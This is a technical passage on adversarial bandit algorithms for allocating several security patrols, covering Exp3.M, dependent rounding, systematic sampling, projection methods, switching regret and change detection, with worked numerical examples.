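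When several weights are large, capping one location can push another over the limit. Suppose there are six locations, three patrols, γ = 0.2 and weights of 20, 8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so that c = 0.375. Location 2 starts below the limit, with a share of 8/32 = 0.25. Capping location 1 alone gives α = 0.375 × 12/0.625 = 7.2, but location 2's weight of 8 exceeds this value. Capping both gives α = 0.375 × 4/0.25 = 6. Coverage is then 1 at locations 1 and 2 and 0.25 at each of the other four, which adds up to 3.

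A program can find the cap by sorting the weights from largest to smallest and adding one location at a time to the capped group until the next weight is below α. The group never exceeds k − 1 locations, because k locations with a coverage of 1 would leave nothing for the others, and the exploration rate guarantees each location at least kγ/K. With 20 locations, four patrols and γ = 0.2, that minimum is 0.04, or one check every 25 rounds on average. This minimum also keeps the exponent in step 5 from exceeding 1, as the minimum in Exp3 does.

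Leaving capped weights unchanged in step 5 does not weaken the regret bound that Uchiya and colleagues prove. The defender is certain to check a capped location and collect its full reward, so no fixed set can earn more than the defender at that location in that round. With a single patrol, c is greater than 1, no location needs a cap, and the steps reduce to ordinary Exp3.

A defender can store logarithms of the weights here too, because rescaling all the weights rescales α by the same factor and leaves the coverage unchanged.

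### Drawing exactly k locations

Step 3 needs a method that always returns k different locations and includes each with its own coverage probability. Flipping a separate biased coin for each location would give the right probabilities but would not always select k locations. In the example with five locations, this would select only location 1 in about 32% of rounds, leaving the second patrol without a location.

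*Distributions on level-sets with applications to approximation algorithms* (Srinivasan, 2001) gives a method for this problem that takes time proportional to K. *Dependent rounding and its applications to approximation algorithms* (Gandhi, Khuller and colleagues, 2006) extends the idea to choosing connections in a network with two groups of nodes. Uchiya and colleagues use the special case in which one group has a single node, and call it DepRound.

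*Dependent rounding* starts from the coverage probabilities and changes two of them at a time until every value is 0 or 1. The locations that end at 1 form the monitored set. In each step, the computer picks two locations i and j whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1. It then computes two amounts:

- a is the smaller of 1 − pᵢ and pⱼ, the most that can move from j to i.
- b is the smaller of pᵢ and 1 − pⱼ, the most that can move from i to j.

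With probability b/(a + b), the procedure moves a from j to i. Otherwise, it moves b from i to j. Either way, at least one of the two values reaches 0 or 1 and doesn't change again, so the procedure ends after at most K steps. The sum stays at k, which is a whole number, so there can never be exactly one value left strictly between 0 and 1.

The table shows one run on the coverage vector (1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Location 1 has coverage 1, so it is in the monitored set from the start.

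| Step | Pair | Possible new values for the pair | Result in this run | All five values afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | (0.5, 0) or (0, 0.5), each with probability 1/2 | (0, 0.5) | 1, 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | (0.75, 0) with probability 2/3, (0, 0.75) with probability 1/3 | (0.75, 0) | 1, 0, 0.75, 0, 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | (1, 0) with probability 3/4, (0, 1) with probability 1/4 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 |

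The patrols go to locations 1 and 3. Location 3 had to win three times to be selected, which happens with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, equal to its coverage. When the defender later estimates the reward at location 3, it divides by this original coverage of 0.25, because the values of 0.5 and 0.75 are used only during the draw.

The same holds for any coverage vector and any choice of pairs. After a step that involves location i, the average of its new value is

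(pᵢ + a)·b/(a + b) + (pᵢ − b)·a/(a + b) = pᵢ + (ab − ab)/(a + b) = pᵢ.

The calculation for j is the same with the signs reversed, and the other locations' values do not change. The average value of every location therefore stays equal to its coverage probability at every step. Each final value is either 0 or 1, so its average is the probability that it is 1. This means location i is in the monitored set with probability pᵢ.

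### Systematic sampling and attacks on two places

A simpler method, which survey statisticians call *systematic sampling*, needs only one random number per round. Klíma, Lisý and Kiekintveld use it for simulated border patrols in *Combining online learning and equilibrium computation in security games*. They lay the coverage probabilities end to end on a line of length k, so each zone occupies a stretch as long as its coverage probability. They then pick a random starting point y between 0 and 1 and send patrols to the zones whose stretches contain y, y + 1, y + 2 and so on. No stretch is longer than 1, so no zone gets two patrols, and each zone's chance of getting one equals the length of its stretch.

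Klíma and colleagues illustrate the method with three patrols and six zones whose coverage probabilities are 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Zone 1 occupies the line from 0 to 0.4, zone 2 from 0.4 to 1.2, zone 3 from 1.2 to 1.8, zone 4 from 1.8 to 2, zone 5 from 2 to 2.4 and zone 6 from 2.4 to 3. A starting point of 0.5 gives the points 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which fall in zones 2, 3 and 6. Across all starting points, the method selects only four of the 20 possible sets of three zones.

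| Starting point y | Monitored set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1, 2, 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1, 3, 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 2, 3, 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 2, 4, 6 | 0.2 |

Every zone has the right coverage, but zones 1 and 5 always get patrols in the same rounds, and zones 1 and 6 never do. In general, systematic sampling produces at most K different sets from one coverage vector.

Dependent rounding makes two given locations less likely to be in the set together than independent draws would. When a step pairs i with j, the average of the product pᵢpⱼ falls by ab. When it pairs one of them with a third location, the average stays the same. The chance that the patrols cover both i and j is therefore at most pᵢpⱼ. For zones 1 and 5, this bound is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, compared with a chance of 0.4 under systematic sampling.

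The choice between the two methods doesn't matter to a smuggler who uses one zone per round, because only the coverage of that zone affects them. It also doesn't matter to an attacker who strikes two zones and counts each success separately. An attacker in zones 1 and 5 can expect to meet 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 patrols per round under either method. The defender's expected reward and the regret bound are also the same under both.

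The sampling method matters when the attacker's success depends on both strikes together. Suppose a saboteur has to cut two power lines at once, one in zone 1 and one in zone 5, because either line alone can carry the load. Under systematic sampling, both zones are unmonitored with probability 0.6. Under dependent rounding, that probability is at most 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.36.

A smuggler who sends two copies of a forged document and needs only one to arrive would choose zones 1 and 6 instead. Under systematic sampling, exactly one of those zones has a patrol in every round, so one copy always gets through. Dependent rounding helps much less against this plan because it also rarely covers both zones. At least one copy still arrives with probability 0.76 or more. A defender who cares most about such attacks would want to cover likely pairs of targets together, which neither method can arrange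 from coverage probabilities alone.

Systematic sampling also reveals more to a scout who spots one patrol during the round. A scout who knows the coverage probabilities and the order of the zones, and sees a patrol in zone 1, can conclude that zone 6 has no patrol. Secretly shuffling the zones before every draw removes these fixed pairings.

Dependent rounding needs a similar precaution, which is to pick the pairs of locations at random. Suppose four locations each have a coverage of 0.5 and the defender has two patrols. If the computer always pairs locations 1 and 2 first, the coverage of one rises to 1 and that of the other falls to 0, so the patrols never cover both. If it picks the pairs at random, each of the six possible sets has a probability of 1/6. The pseudocode in Uchiya and colleagues' paper leaves the choice of pairs open because their regret bound does not depend on it.

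This negative correlation also helps a defender who wants to avoid bad rounds. *Dependent Randomized Rounding via Exchange Properties of Combinatorial Structures* notes that it keeps sums over the chosen locations close to their averages, with the same kind of guarantee as for independent draws. For a given pattern of attacks, a round in which all the patrols find nothing is therefore no more likely than if the locations had been drawn independently. Systematic sampling has no such guarantee, because it can put several busy locations in one set and none of them in the next.

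### Running time, memory and regret compared

Uchiya and colleagues compare Exp3.M with Exp3 over sets and with two other algorithms, ComBand and BOLOM. ComBand, by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, also gives every set a weight, but it estimates the losses of single locations from the total reward of the set. After each round it uses a K × K matrix to divide the shortfall, which is k minus the total, among the locations. Each entry of the matrix is the probability that two given locations are both in the monitored set. With one patrol, the matrix contains only the coverage probabilities, and the calculation reduces to dividing the loss by the probability, as in the loss version of Exp3. ComBand doesn't need to store thousands of weights, because the weight of a set is the product of one number per location, but it must compute and invert the matrix in every round.

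BOLOM adapts a general method for optimising linear functions from limited feedback. It keeps a coverage vector rather than weights. In each round, it shifts this vector slightly in a random direction, draws a set with dependent rounding, and uses the total reward to estimate whether coverage should move in that direction. It then finds the next vector by solving an optimisation problem with a penalty that grows without limit as any coverage probability approaches 0 or 1.

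The table gives the growth rates without constant factors. The last column gives the values of the full bounds for 20 locations, four patrols and 10,000 rounds, over which the patrols could collect a total reward of at most 40,000.

| Algorithm | Time per round | Memory | Growth of the regret bound | Bound in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 over sets | Kᵏ | Kᵏ | √(k³TKᵏ ln K) | about 213,000 |
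| ComBand | kK³ | K³ | √(k³TK ln K) | about 16,600 |
| BOLOM | K³ | K² | k√(K³T ln T) | over 2 million |
| Exp3.M | K(log k + 1) | K | √(kTK ln(K/k)) | about 3,000 |

Exp3.M is best in every column. For daily patrols, the difference in running time hardly matters. With 57 boundary segments and five guards, ComBand needs on the order of 900,000 steps per round and Exp3.M about 190, but a computer can finish either within seconds. The difference in regret bounds matters more, because in the example the bounds for Exp3 over sets and BOLOM exceed the largest possible total reward and so guarantee nothing.

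Exp3.M has an advantage over ComBand and BOLOM partly because it uses the separate reward from each location in the set, while the other two learn only from the total. Of the algorithms in the table, ComBand is the best choice for a defender who receives only totals.

*Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Adversarial Bandit Problem with Multiple Plays* (Vural, Gokcesu and colleagues, 2019) makes a fairer comparison, between algorithms that use separate rewards. It gives the running time of Exp3.M as K log K, the time needed to sort all the weights. Finding only the k largest gives the slightly faster time in the table. The paper also lists OSMD, whose regret grows at the best possible rate, √(kKT). This saves a factor of √(ln(K/k)), which is 1.27 for 20 locations and four patrols. However, the implementation the paper cites takes time proportional to K⁶, or 64 million steps per round for 20 locations,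 which is a lot of computation for so small a gain.

Vural and colleagues also simulated ten locations with five checks per round for 10,000 rounds, and repeated the simulation 100 times. In the first half, five locations had an average reward of 0.6 and the others 0.4. In the second half, the first five fell to 0.4 and the others rose to 0.9. They compared Exp3.M with four other algorithms and with their own, Exp4.MP, which uses the same capping and dependent rounding as Exp3.M but adds a bonus for locations with low coverage. At the halfway point, Exp3.M and Exp4.MP had about the same average total reward, and both were ahead of the other four. Over the whole run, Exp4.MP did better than Exp3.M and its results varied less. The test was mild because the rewards were random draws with averages that changed only once, and no attacker was trying to exploit the algorithms.

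### Projecting the probabilities instead of capping the weights

The loss version of Exp3 can also be extended to several patrols. *Stochastic and Adversarial Combinatorial Bandits* (Combes, Lelarge and colleagues, 2015) presents one such extension, COMBEXP-1, which security papers write as COMB-EXP-1. The published version of the paper, *Combinatorial Bandits Revisited* (Combes, Talebi and colleagues), uses the name COMBEXP for a different algorithm that learns only from totals, so a defender who receives a separate report from each patrol needs the earlier version.

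COMB-EXP-1 keeps a number qᵢ for each location, starting at 1/K. These numbers sum to 1, and the coverage probability of location i is kqᵢ. After the patrols report, the defender divides the loss at each checked location, 1 − xᵢ, by its coverage probability and multiplies qᵢ by exp(−η(1 − xᵢ)/(kqᵢ)), where η is the learning rate. The defender then rescales the numbers to sum to 1.

As with the weights in Exp3.M, some of the results may be too large. No qᵢ may exceed 1/k, since the coverage would then exceed 1. COMB-EXP-1 deals with this through a *projection*, which replaces the numbers with the closest ones that respect the limit. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If q̃ᵢ are the numbers before the projection, the defender needs the qᵢ that make

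q₁ ln(q₁/q̃₁) + … + q_K ln(q_K/q̃_K)

as small as possible, subject to the limit of 1/k and a sum of 1. The solution has a simple form. Some locations sit exactly at 1/k, and all the others are equal to q̃ᵢ multiplied by one common factor.

When γ is close to 0, capping in Exp3.M has the same effect as the projection in COMB-EXP-1, because both fix the largest shares at the limit and keep the rest in proportion. But Exp3.M returns to the uncapped weights after the round, whereas COMB-EXP-1 continues from the projected numbers and also updates locations at the limit.

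Suppose η is 0.08 and the coverage vector is the earlier (1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which corresponds to q = (0.5, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125). The patrols find nothing at location 1 and make a full catch at location 3. The loss at location 1 is 1, so q₁ falls to 0.5 × exp(−0.08) = 0.462. After rescaling, location 1 has a coverage of 0.96 and the others have 0.26. In Exp3.M, the empty check would not have changed location 1's weight.

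Now suppose the full catch comes at location 1 and the patrol at location 3 finds nothing. The estimated loss at location 3 is 1/0.25 = 4, and its number falls to 0.125 × exp(−0.32) = 0.091. Rescaling raises location 1 from 0.5 to 0.518, which is over the limit. The projection brings it back to 0.5 and divides the excess among the others, so the coverage vector becomes (1, 0.268, 0.195, 0.268, 0.268). Exp3.M needs a projection like this whenever a location at the limit yields a full catch and another check yields less than a full catch.

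With η = √(2k ln(K/k)/(KT)), the regret of COMB-EXP-1 is at most √2·√(kKT ln(K/k)). For 20 locations, four patrols and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 1,600, just over half the bound for Exp3.M. COMB-EXP-1 has the same drawbacks as the single-patrol loss version, including the lack of a guaranteed minimum of checks. Klíma and colleagues add 0.0000001 to every qᵢ to prevent numerical errors, but this is too small to prevent blind spots.

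Klíma and colleagues did not know of an efficient way to compute the projection, so they approximated it. They lowered every number above 1/k to 1/k, then rescaled the others so that all the numbers summed to 1. In 10,000 trials on random numbers, this method always came closer to the true projection than an alternative that divided the excess equally. When they made small random changes to the results, they found an improvement less than 1% of the time.

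One pass of cutting and rescaling can still leave a location above the limit. Suppose there are three patrols and four locations, and the numbers after an update are 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. The limit is 1/3, so the pass cuts 0.6 to 0.333. The other three sum to 0.4 and must now sum to 0.667, so each grows by a factor of 5/3, giving 0.333, 0.5, 0.083 and 0.083. Location 2 was below the limit before the pass and is now above it. Its coverage probability would be 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is more than a probability can be.

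Neither way of drawing locations works when a location's coverage exceeds 1. Systematic sampling gives location 2 a stretch of length 1.5, so in half of all rounds it sends two of the three patrols there. Dependent rounding pairs locations 3 and 4, each with a coverage of 0.25, and moves all of it to one of them. That location then stays at 0.5 because there is no other location to pair it with.

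Repeating the pass solves the problem, as long as locations already cut stay at the limit. The second pass cuts location 2 from 0.5 to 0.333. Locations 1 and 2 now account for 0.667, so locations 3 and 4 split the remaining 0.333 and rise to 0.167 each. The numbers are now 0.333, 0.333, 0.167 and 0.167, which give coverage probabilities of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. These probabilities sum to 3.

This is now the exact projection. Locations 3 and 4 have both grown from 0.05 by a factor of 10/3, and the same factor would take locations 1 and 2 to 2 and 1, far above the limit. The argument works in general because the common factor can only grow from one pass to the next, so a location that needed cutting once would still need cutting at the end. Each repeat brings at least one more location to the limit, and at most k − 1 locations can be there, so a defender with four patrols never needs more than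 three passes.

Combes and colleagues recommend interior-point methods, a general family of optimisation techniques, for the projection. These methods are useful when the defender can choose only certain sets of locations, such as connected patrol routes. If the patrols can go to any k locations, the defender can instead use the repeated passes, which need only addition, multiplication and comparison.

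## How the weights respond when attacks persist or move

Exp3.M's weights don't change when a check finds nothing, so a location that attackers have abandoned keeps its coverage until catches elsewhere raise other weights. That can take 20 rounds or 500, depending on how many locations were under attack before the attacks moved. The figures below, for five locations, two patrols and γ = 0.2, are calculated from the update rule, not taken from experiments.

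### How fast a weight grows

In each round, Exp3.M adds kγx̂ᵢ/K to the log weight of every location below the cap. Since the estimate x̂ᵢ is unbiased, the log weight rises by kγxᵢ/K per round on average, whatever the location's coverage. In the example, this average is 0.08 for a location with a reward of 1 in every round.

Higher coverage makes the gains in log weight smaller but more frequent. At a coverage of 0.88, a catch adds 0.09 to the log weight, and catches happen in most rounds. At the minimum coverage of 0.08, a catch adds 1, but catches happen only once every 12.5 rounds on average.

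While a location stays below the cap, its log weight is kγ/K times its total estimated reward since the first round. A catch from the first week therefore counts as much as one from yesterday, and a newly attacked location has to match the total of the previously favoured locations before it gets equal coverage.

### One busy location

Suppose attackers strike only location 1, in every round. After about 21 rounds, location 1 reaches the cap, with a weight 5.41 times that of each other location, or a lead of 1.69 in log weight. Exp3.M then stops updating that weight, so the lead is still about 1.7 after 500 rounds.

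If the attacks now move to location 3, the second patrol is already there in a quarter of rounds, and the first attack it catches there lowers location 1's coverage below 1, as in the earlier example. Location 3 catches up with location 1 after about 21 rounds.

Freezing the weight therefore shortens the algorithm's memory, although Uchiya and colleagues introduced it only to keep coverage from exceeding 1. It also makes the weight a poor record of activity: location 1 has been attacked 500 times, but its log weight is the same as if it had been attacked about 21 times. If attackers leave location 1 and strike nowhere else, its coverage stays at 1 indefinitely, because the weights change only after a catch.

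### Two busy locations

With two patrols and two equally busy locations, the cap gives no such protection. If k locations have equal weights, none of them can have more than 1/k of the total. The largest share that Exp3.M allows before capping is c = (1/k − γ/K)/(1 − γ), and

c − 1/k = γ(1/k − 1/K)/(1 − γ),

which is positive whenever there are more locations than patrols. The k leaders therefore stay below the cap however far ahead of the rest they get. In the example, each has at most half the total weight, and the limit is 0.575.

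The lead of the top two locations grows by 0.08 per round and reaches 40 after 500 rounds. Each of the two then has a coverage of 0.88, and each of the other three locations has 0.08. If the attacks move to location 3, it gains 0.08 per round and needs about 500 rounds to catch up. Until shortly before then, the patrols check it in only 8% of rounds and spend most of their time at the two locations that are no longer attacked.

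In a real run, the two leaders' weights differ by chance, and the larger reaches the cap whenever it is more than 1.35 times the smaller. It then stops growing until the smaller catches up, which slows the pair's growth by only a few per cent. The same happens when one location is busier than the other. If attackers strike location 1 in every round and location 2 in half of all rounds, location 1 soon reaches the cap and can then grow only as fast as location 2, at 0.04 per round. In general, the lead that a newly attacked location has to overcome depends on the kth busiest location.

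| Attacks in the first 500 rounds | Log lead over idle locations | Coverage of a new location just after the move | Rounds until it draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location 1 in every round | 1.7 | 0.25 | about 21 |
| Location 1 in every round, location 2 in half | 20 | 0.08 | about 250 |
| Locations 1 and 2 in every round | 40 | 0.08 | about 500 |

These figures are averages. In the last case, the patrols need about 40 catches at the new location, and the time this takes has a standard deviation of about 75 rounds. With a single patrol there is no cap, so even one busy location builds a lead that takes as long to undo as it took to build. A larger γ doesn't help, because it speeds up the lead's growth as much as its decline.

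### Why low regret permits a slow recovery

Over the 1,000 rounds of the last case, locations 1, 2 and 3 are each attacked 500 times. Monitoring the best fixed pair throughout would catch 1,000 of these attacks. Exp3.M catches about 860 in the first half and roughly 70 in the second, so its regret is about 70. For γ = 0.2, Uchiya and colleagues' upper bound on regret is 367, from the formula (e − 1)γG + (K/γ) ln(K/k), where G is the total for the best fixed set.

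The regret is low because the benchmark also does badly. Two patrols fixed at locations 1 and 2 catch nobody after the move. A defender who moved one patrol to location 3 at the right moment would have collected 1,500, about 570 more than Exp3.M. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) points out that the gap between the best fixed choice and the best changing one can grow in proportion to T, so low regret against the best fixed choice does not guarantee low regret against the best changing one.

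*Switching regret* compares the defender with a stricter benchmark, the best sequence of monitored sets that has at most S segments (at most S − 1 changes). With S = 1 this is ordinary regret, and with S = T the benchmark is perfect foresight. Algorithms that keep switching regret low all discount old catches in some way.

### Restarting at fixed intervals

The simplest remedy is to periodically reset all the weights to 1. If the defender does this every 100 rounds, no lead can grow much beyond 8, and when attacks move to a new location, the next reset is at most about 100 rounds away.

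Each restart also discards what the defender has learned. With two busy locations, coverage drops from 0.88 to 0.4 at both, and the patrols lose roughly 20 arrests while the weights recover. Restarting also raises the regret bound. Applying Exp3.M's bound separately to each of n equal periods and summing gives √n times the bound for a single run, so ten restarts over 1,000 rounds, counting the initial start, raise it from about 250 to about 800.

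Besbes and colleagues describe this as a tension between remembering and forgetting. More past observations reduce the random error in an estimate, but older ones may be out of date. Their algorithm for a single patrol, Rexp3, restarts Exp3 about every (K ln K)^(1/3)·(T/V)^(2/3) rounds. V is a limit on the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in average reward at any one location. For five locations, 1,000 rounds and a single complete move of the attacks, V is 1 and the formula gives a restart about every 200 rounds.

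With this schedule, regret against the best location in each round grows as (KV)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Besbes and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. In practice, V is hard to know in advance because it depends on what the attackers will do. It is easier for a defender to decide how many rounds of poor coverage would be tolerable after a move, and restart at that interval.

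### Sharing weight in every round

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues introduced a gentler method, Exp3.S, in the same 2002 article as Exp3. It is for a single patrol and differs from Exp3 only in the update. After each round, every location receives a small fraction of the total weight W in addition to any reward for a catch:

wᵢ ← wᵢ exp(γx̂ᵢ/K) + (eε/K)·W,

where e is 2.718 and ε is a small number, usually 1/T. An idle location can then no longer fall arbitrarily far behind. With five locations, γ = 0.2 and T = 1,000, the leader's weight grows by about 4% per round, while each idle location receives about 0.05% of the total. These effects balance when an idle location has about 1.3% of the leader's weight, a log lead of 4.3. Ordinary Exp3 would have a lead of 20 after 500 rounds of attacks on the same location. A new location catches up in roughly 100 rounds under Exp3.S and 500 under Exp3.

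If the defender knows S and sets γ accordingly, the switching regret of Exp3.S is at most

2.63√(KT(S ln(KT) + e)).

For five locations, 100,000 rounds and 25 segments, this bound is about 34,000. Exp3's bound against a fixed location, an easier task, is only about 2,400. A defender who doesn't know S can use γ = √(K ln(KT)/T), but the bound then grows in proportion to S rather than √S, and is about 65,000 for the same 25 segments.

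Exp3.MSP, by Vural and colleagues, extends weight sharing to several patrols. It uses the same capping, coverage formula and dependent rounding as Exp3.M. It stores each location's share of the total weight, vᵢ, and updates this share in two steps.

1. For every location below the cap, multiply vᵢ by exp(η(x̂ᵢ + b/(pᵢ√(KT)))), where η = kγ/(2K). The term with b is a bonus that every such location receives whether or not a patrol checked it, and it is largest where coverage is low.
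2. Let each location keep a fraction 1 − β of its result and divide the remaining β equally among the other K − 1 locations. Then rescale the shares to sum to 1.

The recommended β is (S − 1)/(T − 1), the number of moves divided by the number of chances to move. For one move in 1,000 rounds, β is about 0.001. In the example with two busy locations, adding only the second step to Exp3.M limits their lead to about 5 instead of 40, and a new location needs about 60 rounds to catch up instead of 500.

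Exp3.MSP's switching regret grows as √(kSKT), apart from logarithmic factors, and the bound holds with high probability, not only on average. The bound is loose for runs of moderate length. With ten locations, five patrols, three segments, 10,000 rounds and δ, which sets the chance of failure, at 0.01, the bound is about 30,000, while the largest possible regret is 50,000.

Vural and colleagues simulated this case. For the first third of the run, the first five locations had a reward of 1 and the others 0. The two groups swapped rewards for the middle third and swapped back for the last. Throughout the run, Exp3.MSP had lower average regret than both Exp3.S applied to all 252 possible sets and an earlier switching algorithm by György and colleagues, which took longer to find the right locations after each change. The test did not include Exp3.M. By the drift rule, the two groups' weights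 in Exp3.M would have taken the entire middle third to become equal, so it would have spent most of that time monitoring the wrong five locations.

The simulation was favorable to Exp3.MSP in one respect, because all the algorithms received the true values of T and S in advance. In another test, on the response times of university web pages, Vural and colleagues set S to 3 arbitrarily, and Exp3.MSP still did best. This suggests that a rough guess of S can be good enough, at least when nobody is trying to exploit it.

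An algorithm that forgets old attacks quickly is also easier to mislead. If 60 rounds of attacks on a new location are enough for its weight to match those of two locations that were busy for 500 rounds, attackers can use 60 rounds of decoys to draw patrols away. Exp3.M would barely respond to the same decoys. Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, note that a few temporary disturbances and a few real changes can look identical in the record, so the defender may be unable to tell decoys from a real move.

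### When the number of moves is unknown

A defender who doesn't know S would like one algorithm that does as well as Exp3.S for every S. Zhang (2026), in *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary*, showed that this is possible with a single patrol if the attacker fixes all attacks in advance. The algorithm starts Exp3.S with a low learning rate. In about half of the rounds, chosen at random, it tests whether moving some probability to a particular location would have improved results over periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. When the tests have found enough improvement, it doubles the learning rate and restarts.

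The guarantee is more useful for theory than for patrols because it includes a factor of (ln T)⁴, where T is the number of rounds. This factor is already about 2,300 for 1,000 rounds. Even if the unstated constant were 1, the bound for five locations would exceed T until T reached about two trillion.

*Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (Rumi and Cesa-Bianchi, 2026) gives a similar result for a learner that can choose any point in an unbounded space, so the result does not cover choosing k locations from a list.

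Against a reactive attacker, no algorithm can do equally well for every S. Marinov and Zimmert proved this in 2021, and Qian and Wei show that it holds even without random noise in the rewards. Their attacker uses two locations. The first always has a reward of 1/2. The second usually has a reward of 0, but it sometimes rises to 1 for a while when the defender is unlikely to check, and drops back to 0 as soon as the defender does. A poacher who works a neglected valley and leaves when the first ranger appears behaves similarly.

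Checking the second location often wastes rounds when it is empty, but checking it rarely misses the periods when attacks occur there. The attacker also retreats too quickly for the defender to make up the losses from searching. With 10,000 rounds and 100 changes, an algorithm that keeps ordinary regret near √T = 100 must fall behind the best changing choice by on the order of 10,000, while an algorithm designed only for that benchmark could keep the gap to about 1,000.

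### Restarting when the records show a change

Restarting Exp3 on a fixed schedule discards useful information when the attacks haven't moved. Exp3.R, which Burtini and colleagues describe in their survey, restarts Exp3 only when a statistical test detects a change. It runs the test after a set number of exploratory checks. The test ignores declines at locations that were already poor, since these cannot change which location is best.

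*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to many bandit problems, including choosing k locations with a separate report from each. Its method, DAL, adds a change detector and a schedule of forced checks to any suitable bandit algorithm. DAL keeps a history of results for each location. For every point where the history could be split, the detector measures how much better two averages, one before the split and one after, fit the data than a single average does. If the best split improves the fit by more than a threshold, DAL clears everything and starts again.

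For results that are either a catch or nothing, let m be the average of all n results in the history, and a and b the averages of the first s and the remaining n − s. The improvement is

s·kl(a, m) + (n − s)·kl(b, m),

where kl(a, m) = a ln(a/m) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − m)). The threshold in the experiments is ln(n^(3/2)·√T).

Running this test alongside Exp3.M would help greatly in the example with two busy locations. By the time the attacks move, the patrols have checked location 3 about 40 times and found nothing. With T = 1,000, two catches in a row there raise the test value to 8.0, below the threshold of 9.1, and a third raises it to 10.9 and triggers a restart. At a coverage of 0.08, three catches take about 38 rounds. The abandoned locations trigger a restart even sooner. After about 440 checks that all resulted in a catch, two empty checks are enough. If only half of the earlier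 checks had resulted in a catch, it would take 19 empty checks in a row.

Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that when the average rewards change N times, DAL's switching regret grows as √(kKNT), ignoring logarithmic factors, and DAL doesn't need to know N. The proof assumes that rewards are random, that their averages stay constant between changes, and that the changes are large enough and far enough apart to detect. Attackers who choose their moves deliberately can violate all of these assumptions. They might raise their activity slowly to stay below the detection threshold, or provoke false alarms that repeatedly make the defender discard what it has learned.

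The forced checks are also a weakness in security work because DAL makes them in a fixed order that an attacker could learn. They may also be less useful than they appear. In one simulation, DAL chose three of 12 locations for 50,000 rounds and did better than the other algorithms tested. Under the recommended formula, after the forced checks at each start, the next ones would be due only after about 105,000 rounds. So nearly all the evidence of changes must have come from the forced checks at each restart and from ordinary checks, which the experiments also fed to the detector. Exp3.M already explores every location at random, so a defender can run the detector on those results and leave out the fixed schedule.

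### Records that reveal a slow response

Before any attack moves, a defender can use the log weights to estimate how long Exp3.M would take to respond. The defender subtracts an idle location's log weight from the kth highest log weight and divides the difference by kγ/K. The result is the average number of rounds the idle location would need to join the top k if attackers began striking it every round. With a gap of 40, γ = 0.2 and k/K = 0.4, this is 500 rounds. It would be 1,000 if attacks at the new location were worth half as much. A defender who finds this too slow can restart the algorithm or begin sharing weight without waiting for evidence of a move.

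The clearest sign that attacks have moved is that catches stop at locations where coverage remains high and almost constant. Empty checks don't change Exp3.M's weights, so the defender needs a separate count of checks and catches for each location. Another sign is repeated jumps of nearly 1 in the log weight of the same location, since each jump means the defender caught an attack there while coverage was close to the minimum.

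Adding up the importance-weighted estimates over a recent window, such as the last 100 rounds, also helps. A hundred rounds after the attacks move to location 3, its log weight is only about 8, while those of the two previously favoured locations are still about 40. But the recent estimates add up to about 100 for location 3, from around eight catches worth 12.5 each, and to zero for the other two. The sum for location 3 is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 34, so a shorter window would often mislead.

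The record of a quiet location becomes less reliable as the time since its last check grows. At a coverage of 0.08, the average wait between checks is 12.5 rounds, and a location with no catches and no recent checks may be under attack without the defender knowing. The defender should also record which locations were at the cap in each round, because their log weights are frozen in those rounds and understate past activity. Without that record, a location with 500 catches can look like one with 20.

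## What the regret guarantee promises and how long it takes to matter

Uchiya and colleagues prove a limit on the expected regret of Exp3.M that holds for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1. It is

(e − 1)γG + (K/γ) ln(K/k),

where G is the total reward of the best fixed monitored set and the average runs over the defender's random draws. A higher exploration rate γ raises the first term and lowers the second. Since k patrols collect at most k per round, G never exceeds kT. Setting γ = √(K ln(K/k)/((e − 1)kT)), or 1 if that is smaller, balances the two terms for the largest possible G and gives the corollary

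2√(e − 1)·√(kTK ln(K/k)),

which is just under 2.63√(kTK ln(K/k)).

With 20 locations, four patrols and 1,000 rounds, this γ is about 0.068 and the regret bound is about 941. The bound allows for attacks at all four of the best locations in every round, in which case a fixed set could yield a total reward of 4,000. If only one attack occurs per round, no set can yield more than 1,000, so the defender can use γ = 0.137, which lowers the bound to about 470.

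The guarantee is more useful when the attacks are concentrated on a few locations. If all 1,000 attacks fall on the same four locations, Exp3.M catches at least 530 on average. Even coverage, which chooses every set of locations with equal probability, catches 200 on average wherever the attacks fall. If the four busiest locations receive only 400 of the attacks, the regret bound is 329, so Exp3.M is guaranteed to catch only 71 on average. Its guarantee exceeds the 200 from even coverage only when the four busiest locations receive more than about 57% of the attacks, though Exp3.M may well do better than its guarantee.

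### The proof

The proof tracks W, the sum of all the weights. W grows only when the defender makes catches, so the defender's reward limits how large W can get. W is also at least as large as the combined weight of the best fixed set, which grows with that set's estimated rewards. Together, these bounds show that the defender's reward cannot fall far behind that of the best fixed set.

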